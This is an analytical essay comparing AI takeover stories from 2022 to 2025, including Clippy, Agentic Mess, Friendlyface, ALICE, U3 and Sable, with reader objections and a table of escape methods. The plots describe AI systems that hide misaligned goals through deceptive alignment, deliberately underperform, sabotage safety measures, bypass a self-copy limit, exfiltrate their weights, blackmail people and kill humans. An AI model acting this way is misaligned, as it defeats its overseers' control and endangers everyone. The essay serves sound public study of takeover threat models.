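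One reader objected that HQU, in Gwern's story, had never been rewarded for conquest. That objection has less force here, because Magma's model is rewarded for each robbery and moves on to a bigger one, without needing to wonder whether it is Clippy.

The model knows from its audits that a monitoring system limits how many web requests it can send from its own address. It finds twelve American data centres with suitable chips that belong to a different company and spends an hour looking for a way in. It takes over one in Montana, deletes the running jobs and starts a copy of itself there. The copy attacks American banks with ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The original uses information from the infected computers to blackmail people when it needs something done. Another copy, in China, specialises in trading and market manipulation.

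Magma's developers are investigating the odd traffic 20 hours after the first big hack. They get the original switched off within a couple of hours, but persuading officials to shut down the machines in Montana takes eight more. A team of engineers then takes another ten hours to discover copies in China, Iran and Europe. By then, at least 38 hours have passed since the hack. Within 12 of those hours, the S&P 500 has fallen 12%, risen 8% and fallen 7%, a net loss of almost 12%.

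Washington then fails to persuade other governments to trust it and switch off their servers, which is the decisive human failure. In China and Iran, the copies ask the authorities for a large share of the country's compute and offer to use it to wreck American society. Bank of America notices that AI Test's account is growing faster than any account ever has, but keeps quiet because it is making money from it. Epidemics break out after a week. After two weeks the AI can design robots that replace human workers, and it pays people to build the first of them. It then kills the remaining humans so that nothing can interrupt the growth of AI Test's bank balance.

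The sequence from a bank website to a robot army takes a fortnight, and its last steps get a few sentences each. A sceptical reader still praised the story for mostly avoiding the point at which "a miracle occurred", and attacked its earlier steps instead. The reader asked why a company would deliberately train a model to break its own safeguards when it could ask an ordinary model to look for faults. The reader's main objection was to the simulated economy. Engineers struggle to simulate a walking robot with six motors well enough for the real robot to walk, and a realistic simulation of a company would have to include its customers, competitors and suppliers, and so more or less the whole world. The reader also argued that even poor doctoral students watch their robots closely the first time they switch them on, so a rich company would surely watch its money-making AI, probably with help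 from other AIs.

simeon_c replied that language models learn from such varied material that they should cope with the difference between simulation and reality better than robots do, and that walking depends on fine detail more than business plans do. As for supervision, some machine-learning engineers had told simeon_c that a training run can go a day without anyone looking at it. simeon_c admitted that the events were not very likely, but denied that nobody would do such a thing, since people would if it were useful.

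The sceptic's point about simulation is good, but the plot works even if the simulation is bad. The robberies start after Magma has moved the training to the real internet, so the simulated economy only has to make the model competent enough to begin there. The point about supervision is more damaging, because although engineers may well leave an ordinary training run alone overnight, they would be less likely to leave one that trades with strangers under the company's name.

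Another reader asked for stories about benevolent takeovers. Someone replied that only the beginning and end of the existing stories would need rewriting if *instrumental convergence* holds. This is the idea that almost any goal gives an AI a reason to gain power first. A third person asked Microsoft's Bing chatbot for stories in which all goes well. In all four attempts, it credited the crucial breakthrough to a "Dr Alice Chen", and one attempt broke off partway through a long passage praising GPT-12.

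simeon_c drew a practical lesson from the Montana episode. While AI is still at about human level, nearly every takeover requires the model to copy its weights to somebody else's data centre, so protecting the weights from the model itself would be very promising, if anyone could do it. One reader doubted that this was still true. An agent could live on a small server and send its questions to other companies' models over the internet, as any paying customer does, and would then have no weights to carry.

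### Agents that evolve

Agents of this kind take over the internet in *Agentic Mess (A Failure Story)*, a June 2023 story by von Wendt, Bharadia and colleagues. Six people wrote it at AI Safety Camp, where small teams each work on a research project. They wanted to make people aware of how an AI could get out of control, and said they were not making a prediction. They also made a video version.

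The early part reads almost like news. AutoGPT and BabyAGI inspire thousands of specialised agents, including a financial adviser that ruins some of its clients and a virtual prophet who claims to be an archangel. The agents send each other work through online marketplaces, and together they begin to compete with the big laboratories' models. In a comment on LessWrong, Stuart Armstrong recommended labelling the piece as fiction from the start.

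An agent here is a set of scripts wrapped around someone else's language model. At each step of its "core loop", the agent sends the model a request, some context and a list of available tools. The model returns a choice of tool and the settings for it, and the agent runs it. An agent can therefore improve without any change to the model's weights, by rewriting its loop to send better requests or recover from dead ends. One small group of developers builds an agent that does this and gives it the goal of raising its average score on a range of tests, including chess, mathematics and captioning pictures.

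The developers think most talk of AI doom is exaggerated, but they take precautions. They test the agent in a closed environment and add a routine that stops it from running more than one copy of itself. They then connect it to the network of other agents. Its scores jump, then rise slowly, and the developers start checking less often.

One morning a developer finds that the score has barely moved but there are far too many test results. The agent and its copies have been copying themselves until the server is full. The safety routine had returned an error whenever the agent tried to start a copy. The agent's job included fixing its own errors, so it treated the routine as a bug and found a way around it with the help of an outside language model. The developer saves the code and turns off the server, but results keep coming in because some copies are already running elsewhere.

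From here on, the villain is a population of copies. The developers warn other programmers, publish fragments of the code so people can recognise the copies, and send the full code to the safety teams at the big AI companies. Companies write detectors and block requests from agents that want help improving themselves. This works briefly, but the copies differ slightly, and the few that the detectors miss keep multiplying, like bacteria that survive an antibiotic.

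Suppose an average copy makes r new copies before someone deletes it. If r is below 1, the population dies out. A detector that pushes r down to 0.5 for almost every variant clears those variants from the network within a few rounds of copying. But if one variant escapes the detector and keeps an r of 2, a single copy becomes about a thousand after ten rounds. Defenders have to get r below 1 for every variant, including future ones.

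The defenders' next measures make things worse. As they take language models offline, some agents copy whole medium-sized models to other servers in advance. Agents bribe and threaten operators, or beg users for shelter like refugees from a war. They fight each other for computers. Online services fail, supply chains collapse and supermarkets run out of food. The blackouts hurt the strongest agents too, because they need electricity, and one of them offers to help restore order. People accept out of desperation. The agent repairs the networks, the economy recovers, and some people decide that God sent it.

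The AI claims it wants the best possible future for humanity. Safety experts think it still wants higher test scores and pleases humans only because that is currently the easiest way to get more computers. Most people laugh at the experts. The story ends there, although its authors believe such a situation would end with the death of every human and probably most other life.

In the comments, Daniel Kokotajlo objected that the big laboratories would always have the best AI, and that the open-source models of the time were not clever enough to start a self-improving network. He still thought the plot "not completely implausible". Karl von Wendt agreed. The team had picked the scenario because few people had described it in detail and because open source can be dangerous too. He promised that the next story would be more mainstream.

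Kokotajlo objects to one of the assumptions that von Wendt and colleagues list at the end, that no laboratory builds an AGI before the agent gets loose. The story needs this assumption because a sufficiently powerful AGI would probably stop a rival that threatened its plans. The agent also owes much of its early improvement to better models that it reaches through the network. The laboratories can withdraw their own models, and in the story they do, but too late.

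Another reader had always assumed that an AI must be clever to be dangerous, and found a concrete alternative in the story. The reader became less worried after reflecting that an agent that calls a copy of itself normally waits for the answer before it continues. The copies therefore can't multiply freely unless someone lets them run independently in the background, and the reader saw no obvious profit in that. The reply was that many copies can use one language model at the same time, just as many people use ChatGPT. This is true, but it explains only how the copies could all have a model to run on. The story makes the copies independent by having the agent acquire a new tool, and doesn't explain where the tool came from.

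### The assistant everyone trusts

*A Friendly Face (Another Failure Story)* (von Wendt, Bharadia and colleagues, 2023), published two weeks later, is instead about a dangerous AI built by the market leader. In 2026 a company called MegaAI has built Friendlyface, an assistant that advises people on their health, money, marriages and plumbing. It can write messages and book flights, but it always asks first. During training, three other AIs judge each of its decisions. The first considers whether a court would find the decision lawful, the second whether a doctor or psychologist would find it healthy, and the third whether the user will be glad of it in hindsight. MegaAI also trains Friendlyface to encourage people to spend less time with it.

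The safety team tests Friendlyface as hard as it can and finds nothing wrong, but still declares it unsafe. The tests show that Friendlyface knows it is an AI awaiting release, so if it had a harmful goal, it would also know that it should behave well until then. Researchers call this *deceptive alignment*, and it is the same problem as the well-behaved AI in Bostrom's sandbox. The team explains that no existing method can settle the question. The managers, who have heard that a competitor is about to launch, offer four more weeks and will cancel the launch only if the team can prove deception in that time. The team accepts. After four weeks it has nothing conclusive, and MegaAI releases Friendlyface. The head of the team resigns and warns the press.

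The team later explains the possible source of the bad goal to the only two executives who will attend a meeting. Training selects a model that scores well on the goal the company chose, but the model may do so while pursuing a different goal. Christiano's 2021 story described an "outer" failure, whereas Friendlyface's failure is "inner", because its three judges might have described a good goal and it still learned another one. The chief compliance officer compares Friendlyface to a teenage daughter who behaves nicely only while her parents are watching. The next day MegaAI fires the new head of safety over documents that seem to show secret dealings with a competitor.

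Friendlyface gains power by being good at its job. Users report saved marriages and relief from depression, and MegaAI becomes the most valuable company in history. Strange things happen, though none of them proves anything by itself. Rivals lose data, and their best engineers leave for MegaAI. A magazine finds records that partly support the suspicion that Friendlyface is behind this, but another report then accuses one of the magazine's reporters of taking bribes. A safety researcher at MegaAI dies by suicide, and leaked stories about drugs and a broken relationship satisfy the public's curiosity.

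Unlike the millions of AI assistants that Astral Codex Ten described, Friendlyface is one system with one goal. Someone who takes its advice on changing jobs or choosing a shop sees only one small, sensible suggestion, and nobody can see whether all the suggestions together amount to a plan.

The best scene takes place at a mountain retreat where the managers have banned all electronic devices. The chief financial officer admits that Friendlyface writes all her emails and that she presses "send" without always knowing who the recipient is or why the message is necessary. The chief executive points to the soaring revenue. She asks him whether he would fire her or Friendlyface if he had to choose. He says he would fire her, of course, and laughs uneasily. She later leaves to find a job where she can decide something, and is still unemployed when the story ends.

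A year after the launch, the directors take "suggestions" from their assistants that read like orders. MegaAI is building automated factories and more data centres than its services need, and even its managers cannot explain why. American officials worry, but they would rather have such power in the United States than in China, and MegaAI lobbies against every concrete plan for oversight. Friendlyface knows its opponents so well, and has such control over their devices and bank accounts, that a hint is enough to discourage most of them. It has the stubborn ones fired, jailed or killed in faked accidents. A few people carry out suicide attacks on data centres but do little damage. Everyone else enjoys luxury and world peace until the AI decides it no longer needs them.

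Kokotajlo found this story more realistic than the open-source one and thought a takeover by persuasion was much more likely than most people think. He complained that the plot left out hacking and AI's contribution to AI research, as though neither mattered. In response, the authors added a few lines to the retreat, in which the financial officer points out that earlier versions of Friendlyface had developed the improvements in the current one.

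One reader objected that nobody could say whether the outcome was bad without knowing Friendlyface's goal. A member of the team answered that an AI with almost any goal would probably turn the Earth into computers to make itself more intelligent, and that humanity would die as a side effect. The team left this out of the story because they had not discussed it thoroughly enough. A sceptic thought the Earth was a strange choice, since it holds a tiny fraction of the solar system's resources and is too warm for computers, and suggested that Pluto would be better. This weakens the argument for extinction, but the people in the story would still have lost control of their affairs if the AI built its computers elsewhere.

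The same sceptic argued that MegaAI could have used each generation of AI to align the next. If each new system were 50% more capable than the last and its values drifted by 0.1%, then after 32 generations capability would have grown about 430,000-fold, while the drift would total only about 3% (the sceptic wrote 4%). An opponent asked how anyone could know there would be 32 steps, and estimated that AI researchers outnumber those working on alignment by roughly a thousand to one. A more basic problem is that the calculation assumes people can measure the drift and stop when it gets too large, but Friendlyface passes every test MegaAI gives it.

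The authors list their assumptions, as they did for the first story: language models can grow into AGI without meeting a major obstacle, no effective regulation arrives in time, and companies keep racing. They drew some inspiration from accounts of how the films *WarGames* and *The Day After* changed Ronald Reagan's mind about cyberattacks and nuclear war, and they hoped to reach people outside the forums.

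### The briefing on ALICE

*Scale Was All We Needed, At First* (Mukobi, 2023), which has the most votes of the four stories, describes one way that AGI might arrive by January 2025. Gabriel Mukobi published it on 18 December 2023, but LessWrong displays a date in February 2024 because Mukobi reposted it. Mukobi called the story hasty, expected most of its guesses to be wrong, and wrote it to stretch the imagination about very short timelines. In the comments, Mukobi gave about three years as a more typical expectation.

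The whole story is a conversation in early January 2025, during which the lights occasionally flicker. Doctor Browning is briefing Director Yarden, whose Superintelligence Defense Institute is a week old. Browning has already written her a 118-page report.

According to Browning, the trouble started in January 2024, when OpenAI and Google DeepMind separately turned language models into agents that optimise a goal by combining them with the kind of tree search MuZero uses. The systems, QStar-2 and MuTokenZero, could keep improving at almost any task "as long as you gave them a number to increase". OpenAI used its system for marketing and stock trading, and DeepMind used its own for science. This brought back the dangers of reward-maximising AI, which safety researchers had hoped language models would avoid. The story gives no more specific source for ALICE's bad goal, since Browning doesn't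 know all of ALICE's motives.

Human failures accumulate over the summer. In June OpenAI's safety staff lose a power struggle, and many leave. Their departure starts rumours of a powerful secret technology, and in July hackers with Russian support steal the weights of an early QStar-2. The weights soon circulate on the internet, and many more organisations join the race. DeepMind gets ahead by automating more and more of its AI research. On 26 December its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, announces that its most advanced model has escaped by manipulating Google employees and exploiting zero-days, and is running without permission in at least seven Google data centres.

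Within days, people lose millions of dollars to scams or receive oddly specific threats that force them to deliver raw materials to strangers. Attacks on infrastructure begin, and some rioters blame the banks for their lost savings. Other people join cults that worship a digital god, and the government learns the name ALICE through them. Browning's one piece of good news is that ALICE still needs chips, money and perhaps materials for robots, so it might be willing to trade. Then an assistant reports that "She" has called President Biden on a secure line and has demands. The story ends with Browning wishing the director luck.

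Readers enjoyed working out ALICE's plans. One noticed that it seems to have waited until the president's adviser had heard the full briefing before calling the president. Another found the name too sinister for a machine that understands public relations, and someone proposed "Samantha". Several asked why nobody shuts ALICE down. One answer was that it might not need the big data centres. If it had copied itself to 100 million ordinary devices, a government that shut down 99.99% of them would still leave 10,000 running. On this view, ALICE offers to trade to gain time.

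Another reader thought the whole crisis unrealistic, because a superintelligent AI would foresee that people might bomb data centres and would cooperate until it could win in a single move. The best reply was that AIs built from language models are consistently overconfident, so one might well try too early. ALICE's position makes sense if it escaped before it was ready, but much less sense if, as Browning believes, it is probably smarter than anyone who has ever lived.

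One commenter read the story as a call for research on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model. Mukobi disagreed, saying that coordination, governance and security would matter more if AGI were really only a year away.

### Mukobi's year and the real 2024

The central technical guess came partly true, about eight months late. In September 2024 OpenAI introduced o1, a model trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. Its answers improved with more of this training and with more time to think. The method worked best where a computer could check the answer, as in mathematics and programming, which fits the line about giving the model a number to increase. But it did not produce agents that could master every task. On 20 December 2024, six days before ALICE escapes in the story, OpenAI announced a stronger successor, o3, for which it was still seeking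 outside safety testers.

Mukobi's prediction about tree search was less accurate. Tree search did help DeepMind's AlphaProof, which combined a language model with the methods of DeepMind's game-playing programs. Together with a second system for geometry, AlphaProof reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2024. In that case too, a computer could check every step. For more general reasoning, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported in January 2025 that its attempts at tree search had run into problems and that simpler reinforcement learning had worked. OpenAI did not publish details of how it trained o1.

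The other main guesses turned out as follows.

| In the story | By the end of January 2025 |
|---|---|
| April 2024: Google and Microsoft bend their terms of service to gather videos, emails and chats for training | Reporters had found that OpenAI transcribed more than a million hours of YouTube videos |
| By mid-2024: researchers can pick out concepts inside models as large as GPT-3, but can't detect deception in the biggest models | Anthropic and OpenAI had used the same technique on Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4, and still could not reliably detect deception |
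| June 2024: many safety researchers leave OpenAI, and a new alignment laboratory appears | Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever had left in May, OpenAI had dissolved the team they led, and Sutskever had co-founded Safe Superintelligence in June |
| July 2024: hackers steal OpenAI's weights, which spread online | No such theft had become public, but in the same month Meta had released the weights of its largest model, Llama 3.1, for anyone to download |
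| August 2024: AI does about half of DeepMind's AI research | Google had said in October that AI generated more than a quarter of its new code, which engineers then reviewed |
| By December 2024: AI models no longer make things up | Leading models still did |
| December 2024: a model escapes from DeepMind | No developer had reported an escape |

A later reader was startled by how many of the "sociological predictions" had come true while the technical ones lagged. Only a month before the story appeared, OpenAI's board had dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and taken him back within days, and Browning refers to the events of June as "another coup attempt". The dismissal made further trouble between the company and its safety staff fairly easy for Mukobi to predict.

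The technical guesses depend on one another more closely. In the story, the January agents make it possible to automate research in August, and automated research produces the model that escapes in December. Real events diverged from the story at the first step, because reasoning models arrived later than it predicted and were narrower than QStar-2. The missed dates therefore count heavily against Mukobi's one-year timetable, but they are little evidence about whether a laboratory that had reached the August stage could have contained its model.

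## The stories of 2025: U3, a sceptic's reply and Sable

Mukobi's readers learn about ALICE from a government adviser after the model has escaped. A February 2025 story by Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, begins earlier, while the AI is still working for the company that built it. LessWrong gives its reading time as 29 minutes, compared with 8 minutes for Mukobi's story.

### U3

*How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 years* (Clymer, 2025) starts in early 2025, and humans lose power about two years later. This outline is based on a published abstract that an AI wrote, so it gives the order of events but few of the scenes or reasons.

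At the start, AI models have learned to operate a computer and are improving quickly. They lead to U3, a far more powerful system. Its developer trains it in self-improvement loops, in which U3's own work helps make it more capable. U3 soon automates the company's research and development. Some people worry that its goals may be wrong and that nobody can follow its internal reasoning any more. Hardly anyone acts on these worries because competition between companies and between countries is fierce.

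The worries are justified, because U3 has developed misaligned goals and hides them by cooperating. Once it is superintelligent, it secretly takes control of the company's infrastructure and sabotages the safety measures. It then spreads around the world, to rival countries and to independent rogue networks.

U3 uses false intelligence to provoke a conventional war between major powers, which weakens the people who might resist it. Then it releases fast-spreading engineered diseases, including *mirror life*, microbes built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary organisms. Society collapses. U3 has prepared hidden industrial bases and recruited human collaborators, so it can build faster than what remains of the world's governments. The few survivors end up in environments that U3 manages.

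Clippy leaves MoogleBook on its first night and gathers power outside, whereas U3 defeats its own company first. This changes which defences could work. simeon_c's 2023 advice to protect the weights from the model itself is much less useful if the model already controls the computers meant to protect them. The company in Clymer's story would have to catch U3 while it still depends on people to run its training, which is also when it has the strongest reason to behave well.

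The other novelty is that U3 prepares its industry before it strikes, so Clymer's plot includes the factories that one reader found lacking in Gwern's. Clymer also distinguishes destruction from domination. Control of one company does not give U3 a decisive strategic advantage, because governments could still bomb its data centres. War and disease leave them unable to do so, and the hidden bases let U3 carry on without them.

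The preparation also gives people more chances to notice. A copied file may leave few traces, but an industrial base needs land, electricity and deliveries, all of which U3 has to hide from governments that are still functioning. U3 therefore needs good luck for much longer than Clippy, which needed it for only a week.

### Disaster by mediocre AI

U3 and most of its predecessors win because they become much cleverer than people. In 2025 a sceptic on the Effective Altruism Forum, who generally dismissed such stories, wrote one in which AI destroys civilisation while remaining dumber than humans.

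The story opens with a corporation called Vastum buying a small architecture firm, firing 99% of the architects and replacing them with a chatbot. Thom Bradley, a property developer who hates modern architecture, uses the chatbot to design an art deco apartment block with an ornate flight of steps. The pictures look splendid, but the basement is in the wrong place for the pipes and there is no boiler room. The windows let in so much summer heat that the residents' cooling bills rise sharply. Black mould grows on the walls, and people in wheelchairs can't climb the steps to get in.

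The chatbot had only been filling in a form with entries such as the number of storeys and the floor material. A conventional program then assembled ready-made rooms, squeezing them where they didn't fit. Whenever Thom sounded frustrated, underpaid workers in India secretly took over from the chatbot. The one remaining architect had a very short deadline to replace the materials with cheaper ones that looked similar. Thom still makes a bigger profit than he would have with real architects, because Vastum sells its designs at a loss and investors cover the difference. Only the residents suffer, and they have little choice because of a housing shortage.

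The same thing then happens to almost every profession. The world economy depends on enthusiasm for AI, so the companies need AI to take over jobs whether or not it can do them. When academics point out that AI-planned roads make traffic worse, the companies start a campaign against experts. People let chatbots do more and more of their thinking, and AI reaches human level mainly because humans become less capable. Most AI safety campaigners believe that superintelligence is imminent, which helps Vastum's sales.

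Planes crash after 90% of air traffic controllers lose their jobs. A true believer from Vastum takes charge of US military reform and, on a chatbot's advice, adds AI to the nuclear warning system. Before anyone connects it to the missiles, the chief executive asks a chatbot ten times whether this is a good idea. A few months later, the system mistakes escaped balloons for an attack and starts a nuclear war.

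No AI gains control over humanity in this story, so it is not strictly a takeover story. The software has no goals of its own, and people give it each job. The sceptic's point is that an AI with the best intentions can still kill people by being bad at its work, so neither better security at the laboratory nor perfect alignment would help.

A long list of present-day problems, with sources, follows the fiction. Vastum's hidden workers have real counterparts. Self-driving taxis run by the company Cruise needed help from remote operators every four or five miles, and workers in India reviewed 70% of the transactions in Amazon's supposedly automatic shops. An American eating-disorder charity announced that it would replace its staff with a chatbot, which recommended that people focus on losing weight. The sceptic asked a leading Google model to compare two pictures of elephants without uploading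 any, and it described both in detail.

These examples show that the separate ingredients of incompetence exist, as Gwern's links did for ability, but the author still has to combine them. They support the architecture story well but hardly support the nuclear war. The sceptic admitted that the known military uses of AI were far from putting a chatbot in charge of launching nuclear weapons. Some of the examples also count against the plot. Nobody in the story ever withdraws an AI system, but the charity withdrew its chatbot shortly after the bad advice came out.

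The sceptic thought the scenario very unlikely, partly because the public already disliked AI and would probably demand regulation long before things got so bad. The story avoids this objection by having a small, rich elite take over politics and the media. The sceptic still considered the scenario more likely than the usual kind of AI doom, because it needs much less capable machines. The danger could also continue as AI improved, as long as people's trust in it grew faster than its ability.

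The sceptic's case that AI would stay mediocre rested partly on language models' poor results on olympiad mathematics, but by July 2026 AI systems were getting full marks at the International Mathematical Olympiad. This makes a long period of bad chatbots in every profession less plausible. The point about trust still holds, since people can rely too much on a good system as well as a bad one.

### Sable

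In September 2025 a takeover story appeared outside the forums, in a 272-page book for general readers. The book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Yudkowsky had written in 2008 about humans escaping from a simulation. He also founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Soares is president. According to Transformer's *Book Review*, the book first explains why superintelligence would be dangerous, then gives a concrete scenario of how everybody might die, and ends with proposed solutions. The scenario takes up chapters 7 to 9, and SuperSummary's study guide to the book describes its plot in detail.

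A company called Galvanic has trained an AI named Sable. Sable has a long-term memory like a person's, thinks better the more machines it runs on, and does most of its reasoning in long lists of numbers instead of words. Galvanic tests it overnight on hard mathematical problems, including the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. The test runs for 16 hours on 200,000 GPUs, the chips that train and run AI models.

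AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a set of notes to a video version of the story, includes the book's figures for how much thinking this is. Sable produces 100 of its lists, or vectors, per second on each GPU:

- Sable: 100 × 200,000 × 57,600 seconds = 1.152 trillion vectors
- A person thinking 200 words a minute for 16 hours a day: about 70 million words a year

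If each vector is worth one word, the person would need about 16,400 years. The book rounds the first figure down to a trillion and gets 14,000 years.

Sable uses about 13,000 parallel trains of thought for the mathematics and the rest to gather knowledge and improve its own thinking. After an hour, it thinks in concepts so unfamiliar that Galvanic's monitors can no longer reliably recognise a plan to escape. It realises it could get more of what it wants if it were free. It has no direct access to the internet, so it uses Galvanic's training process instead.

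Galvanic plans to train Sable the next day on the night's results. The standard method, *gradient descent*, adjusts a model's weights to make whatever it did on the way to a good answer more likely in future. Sable therefore keeps repeating the thoughts it wants later versions to have while it solves problems. It solves a few modest theorems but holds back a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, because that would attract attention. The pleased engineers run the training, which builds Sable's plan into the product they release to corporate customers a few days later.

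Once the copies are running on customers' networks, they begin to coordinate. They steal their own weights, an eight-terabyte file, which makes Sable about a sixth the size of Clippy. They also obtain 2,000 GPUs, 1% of the number in the overnight test. Sable would like to become more intelligent, but gradient descent would change its goals, and it isn't clever enough to redesign itself by hand. It therefore has to conquer the world at roughly its existing level of ability. No AI in the earlier stories chose to stay at its existing level for this reason.

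Galvanic is preparing Sable-mini, a smaller version for the public. Sable breaks in and replaces Sable-mini's weights with ones it designed itself. Over the next two months, copies of Sable-mini befriend lonely people, swindle others, and earn money as remote freelancers, using generated video for the job interviews. After another three months, Sable's main worry is competing AI, so it sabotages rival companies. But it cannot reach some military laboratories whose networks have no outside connection, and one of them might build a competitor.

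Sable needs to weaken humanity's control without losing the people who keep its power stations and chip factories running. It plans a disease whose treatment it controls, so that it can choose whom to save. It builds a specialised, obedient version of itself to design the virus, which escapes from an institute in San Francisco through a chain of odd accidents. Victims have what seems to be a mild cold and about a month later develop 12 types of cancer. Existing drugs treat only eight of them and are in short supply.

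Sable-mini can propose a personal cure after studying a patient's genome for an hour, so humanity gives it every GPU in the world. Researchers halve the time it needs. The desperate people in *Agentic Mess* also accept an AI's help, but Sable created this emergency on purpose. After six months, 10% of humanity is dead and nobody resists automation any longer. The cancers come back, and robots replace the workers who die.

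Three years after leaving Galvanic, Sable understands its own mind well enough to improve it without changing its goals, and quickly becomes superintelligent. It invents molecular machines, lets the oceans boil to cool its reactors, and turns the planets into computers and spacecraft. Humans die out, either because Sable kills them deliberately or as a side effect of the construction.

### The argument over the sudden jump

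Reviewers who thought AI might well be dangerous still criticised the book. Transformer complained that it made too many assumptions with too little support, and The Spectator's *The end is nigh* described the argument as urgent but poorly developed. Clara Collier made the most specific objection in *More Was Possible* (2025), that fast takeoff plays a major part in the Sable chapters but Yudkowsky and Soares give it only two sentences in the introduction and never defend it.

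This disagreement bears on the book's main conclusion. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that humanity will get only one try at aligning a superintelligence. Collier replied that if AI improves gradually, researchers can learn from the failures of weaker systems and will get more than one try. Yudkowsky responded to an early version of the review by denying that his case depended on fast takeoff.

Max Harms, who works at MIRI, defended the book in *Contra Collier on IABIED* (2025). Harms pointed out that Sable does not go through an intelligence explosion until it controls the planet. The authors wrote the plot this way to show that their argument did not need one. Harms also compared superintelligence to an asteroid on course for Earth. However much engineers know about spacecraft, they get only one chance to deflect the asteroid, because a failure would kill everyone who could learn from the attempt.

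In the comments, Collier conceded that the review's term for the book's assumption was too extreme, but still thought the story needed a radical break between Sable and earlier AIs, in which Sable wakes up overnight with a new ability and desire to escape, and Galvanic's safety methods, which worked on previous models, all fail at once. Collier called this "a parable, not an argument". Another commenter replied that earlier models in the book had similar thoughts and lacked only the ability to act on them. The commenter added that the engineers, not Sable, had introduced reasoning in numbers, and that the leap in performance came from several plausible advances together.

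Harms and Collier are partly talking about different things. Harms is right that Sable doesn't improve itself into a superintelligence before it wins. But in a single night it does become far more capable than its makers realise, and nearly everything else follows from this. The commenter's reply makes the jump easier to understand, but the jump is still just as large.

A critic elsewhere on LessWrong explained why the size of the jump matters. Galvanic's engineers are impressed by modest theorems, though Sable could have proved the Riemann hypothesis. The whole test takes 3.2 million GPU-hours, or about $6 million to $13 million at $2 to $4 an hour. If such ability were that cheap, slightly weaker systems should already have changed science, business and safety research, yet the world around Galvanic looks ordinary and no other AI does anything important. The critic also expected a company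 to first find a poor version of a new scaling method and study it on a small scale. A defender replied that progress comes in jumps, some of which could be too large for the safeguards, and that a company that has made a new method work usually runs it next on at least twice as much compute.

In its video, AI in Context tried to do without some of the book's inventions. Its Sable reasons in ordinary text, runs as many separate copies and retrains its own weights, like a larger version of existing models. AI in Context thought this showed that a dangerous situation might not require a major breakthrough in design. These changes make Sable more familiar, but the plot still depends on Galvanic failing to notice how capable it is.

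On the book's website, in *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?*, Yudkowsky and Soares call their story an "especially slow and comprehensible scenario". Galvanic could have told Sable to improve itself, and the plot could have gone almost straight from the overnight test to superintelligence. They also made Galvanic more careful than they expect the most reckless companies to be. They explain in *Why is Galvanic depicted as being fairly careful?* that readers might otherwise have attributed Sable's success to the writers' cynicism about AI companies.

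In an afterword, they present everything in the story except the ending as illustration. They compare humanity to someone playing chess against Stockfish, a program far stronger than any human. Anyone can predict that Stockfish will win, even without being able to predict its moves. The comparison is sound once the machine is that much stronger, but Collier and the critic on LessWrong doubt that it would get so far ahead before anyone had learned how to handle it.

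The disclaimer also makes the story hard to use as evidence for the book's title, since Sable supports a claim about what could happen rather than the title's claim that everyone dies. Collier would have accepted an unacceptably high chance of this, but objected to the certainty. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) attacked the book's reliance on parables more generally in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They had a stake, since they were replying to critics who said that the work of their company, Mechanize, would destroy the world.

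The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* was friendlier to the story. The reviewer, a parent, found it easy to believe that a superintelligence could outwit everyone, because small children's plots against adults fail for reasons the children cannot foresee. The reviewer thought the weakest part of the book was the idea that a laboratory might stumble into superintelligence overnight. That idea matters a great deal for policy, because if it could happen, governments would have to act before they had proof of danger. The reviewer was unconvinced, but still thought it outrageous that companies were trying to build a superintelligence at all.

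## Hacking and escape, from the stories to 2026

Sable becomes cleverer overnight but still has to get out of Galvanic's computers. Most of the AIs in the other stories also have to escape, and they do it in similar ways. In this comparison of the seven main stories, *left out* means the writer skips the step or never reaches it.

| AI and year | Source of the bad goal | Hacking | Self-exfiltration | Disease or other weapon | Human helpers | Time taken |
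|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clippy (2022) | A text about an evil AI, and a reward it can rewrite | A website, a cryptocurrency, Linux | On the first night | Nuclear war, plagues, tiny machines; details *left out* | Hired go-betweens | About a month |
| Magma's model (2023) | Reward for profit | Banks and data centres | To Montana, then abroad | Epidemics (cause *left out*), robots | Chinese and Iranian officials, blackmail victims, paid robot builders | Two weeks to the first robots; the rest *left out* |
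| The agents of *Agentic Mess* (2023) | Orders to raise test scores | Their own safety routine | Scripts first, whole models later | *Left out* | Operators who take bribes or give in to threats | Unclear; ends before any killing |
| Friendlyface (2023) | Training that went wrong; the goal itself *left out* | Hinted at | None | Faked accidents; the final killing *left out* | Its managers and users | More than a year |
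| ALICE (2023) | *Left out* | Google, then public infrastructure | Across Google's data centres, possibly beyond | Attacks on infrastructure; disease *left out* | Manipulated staff, cult members | Ends about two weeks after the escape |
| U3 (2025) | Self-improvement training | Its own developer's systems | To rival countries and rogue networks | War, engineered diseases | Recruited collaborators | About two years |
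| Sable (2025) | Wants that Galvanic did not intend | Galvanic and its rivals | From customers' networks | A virus that causes cancer | Lonely people, employers, cancer researchers | About three years |

### Why the AI has to leave

A program runs on computers whose owner can switch them off. Clippy considers this on its first night. It reasons that a stealthy campaign over years or decades would have a better chance than a rush, but only if nobody has noticed the escape. While a single copy exists, Gwern writes, "any blow is fatal". A copy on a stranger's machine removes that weakness. Magma's engineers discover that once there are copies in several countries, switching them all off requires diplomacy.

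Hacking suits these plots because an AI can do it without a body and mostly without waiting for people. In its first few days, Clippy uses hacking to escape and to get money and computers. Friendlyface doesn't need to escape because its owners would never switch off the source of their fortune. An AI needs to escape only if it expects people to turn against it before it is strong enough to stop them.

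To escape, a model has to reach its own weights, get them past the developer's defences, find money, find enough computers of the right kind, and keep running after somebody notices. Writers often cover all this in a page. A real model could fail at any step. If it had an 80% chance of success at each of the five, those chances would multiply to about a one in three chance of completing the escape.

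### What the early tests measured

The first writers had little data to go on. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) began testing the leading models in November 2023, after four of the seven stories had come out. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), the best models of early 2023 could handle hacking tasks that take an expert less than ten minutes. In the institute's self-replication tests that year, they succeeded about 5% of the time. An AI that could rob banks or escape from Google was therefore far beyond anything that existed.

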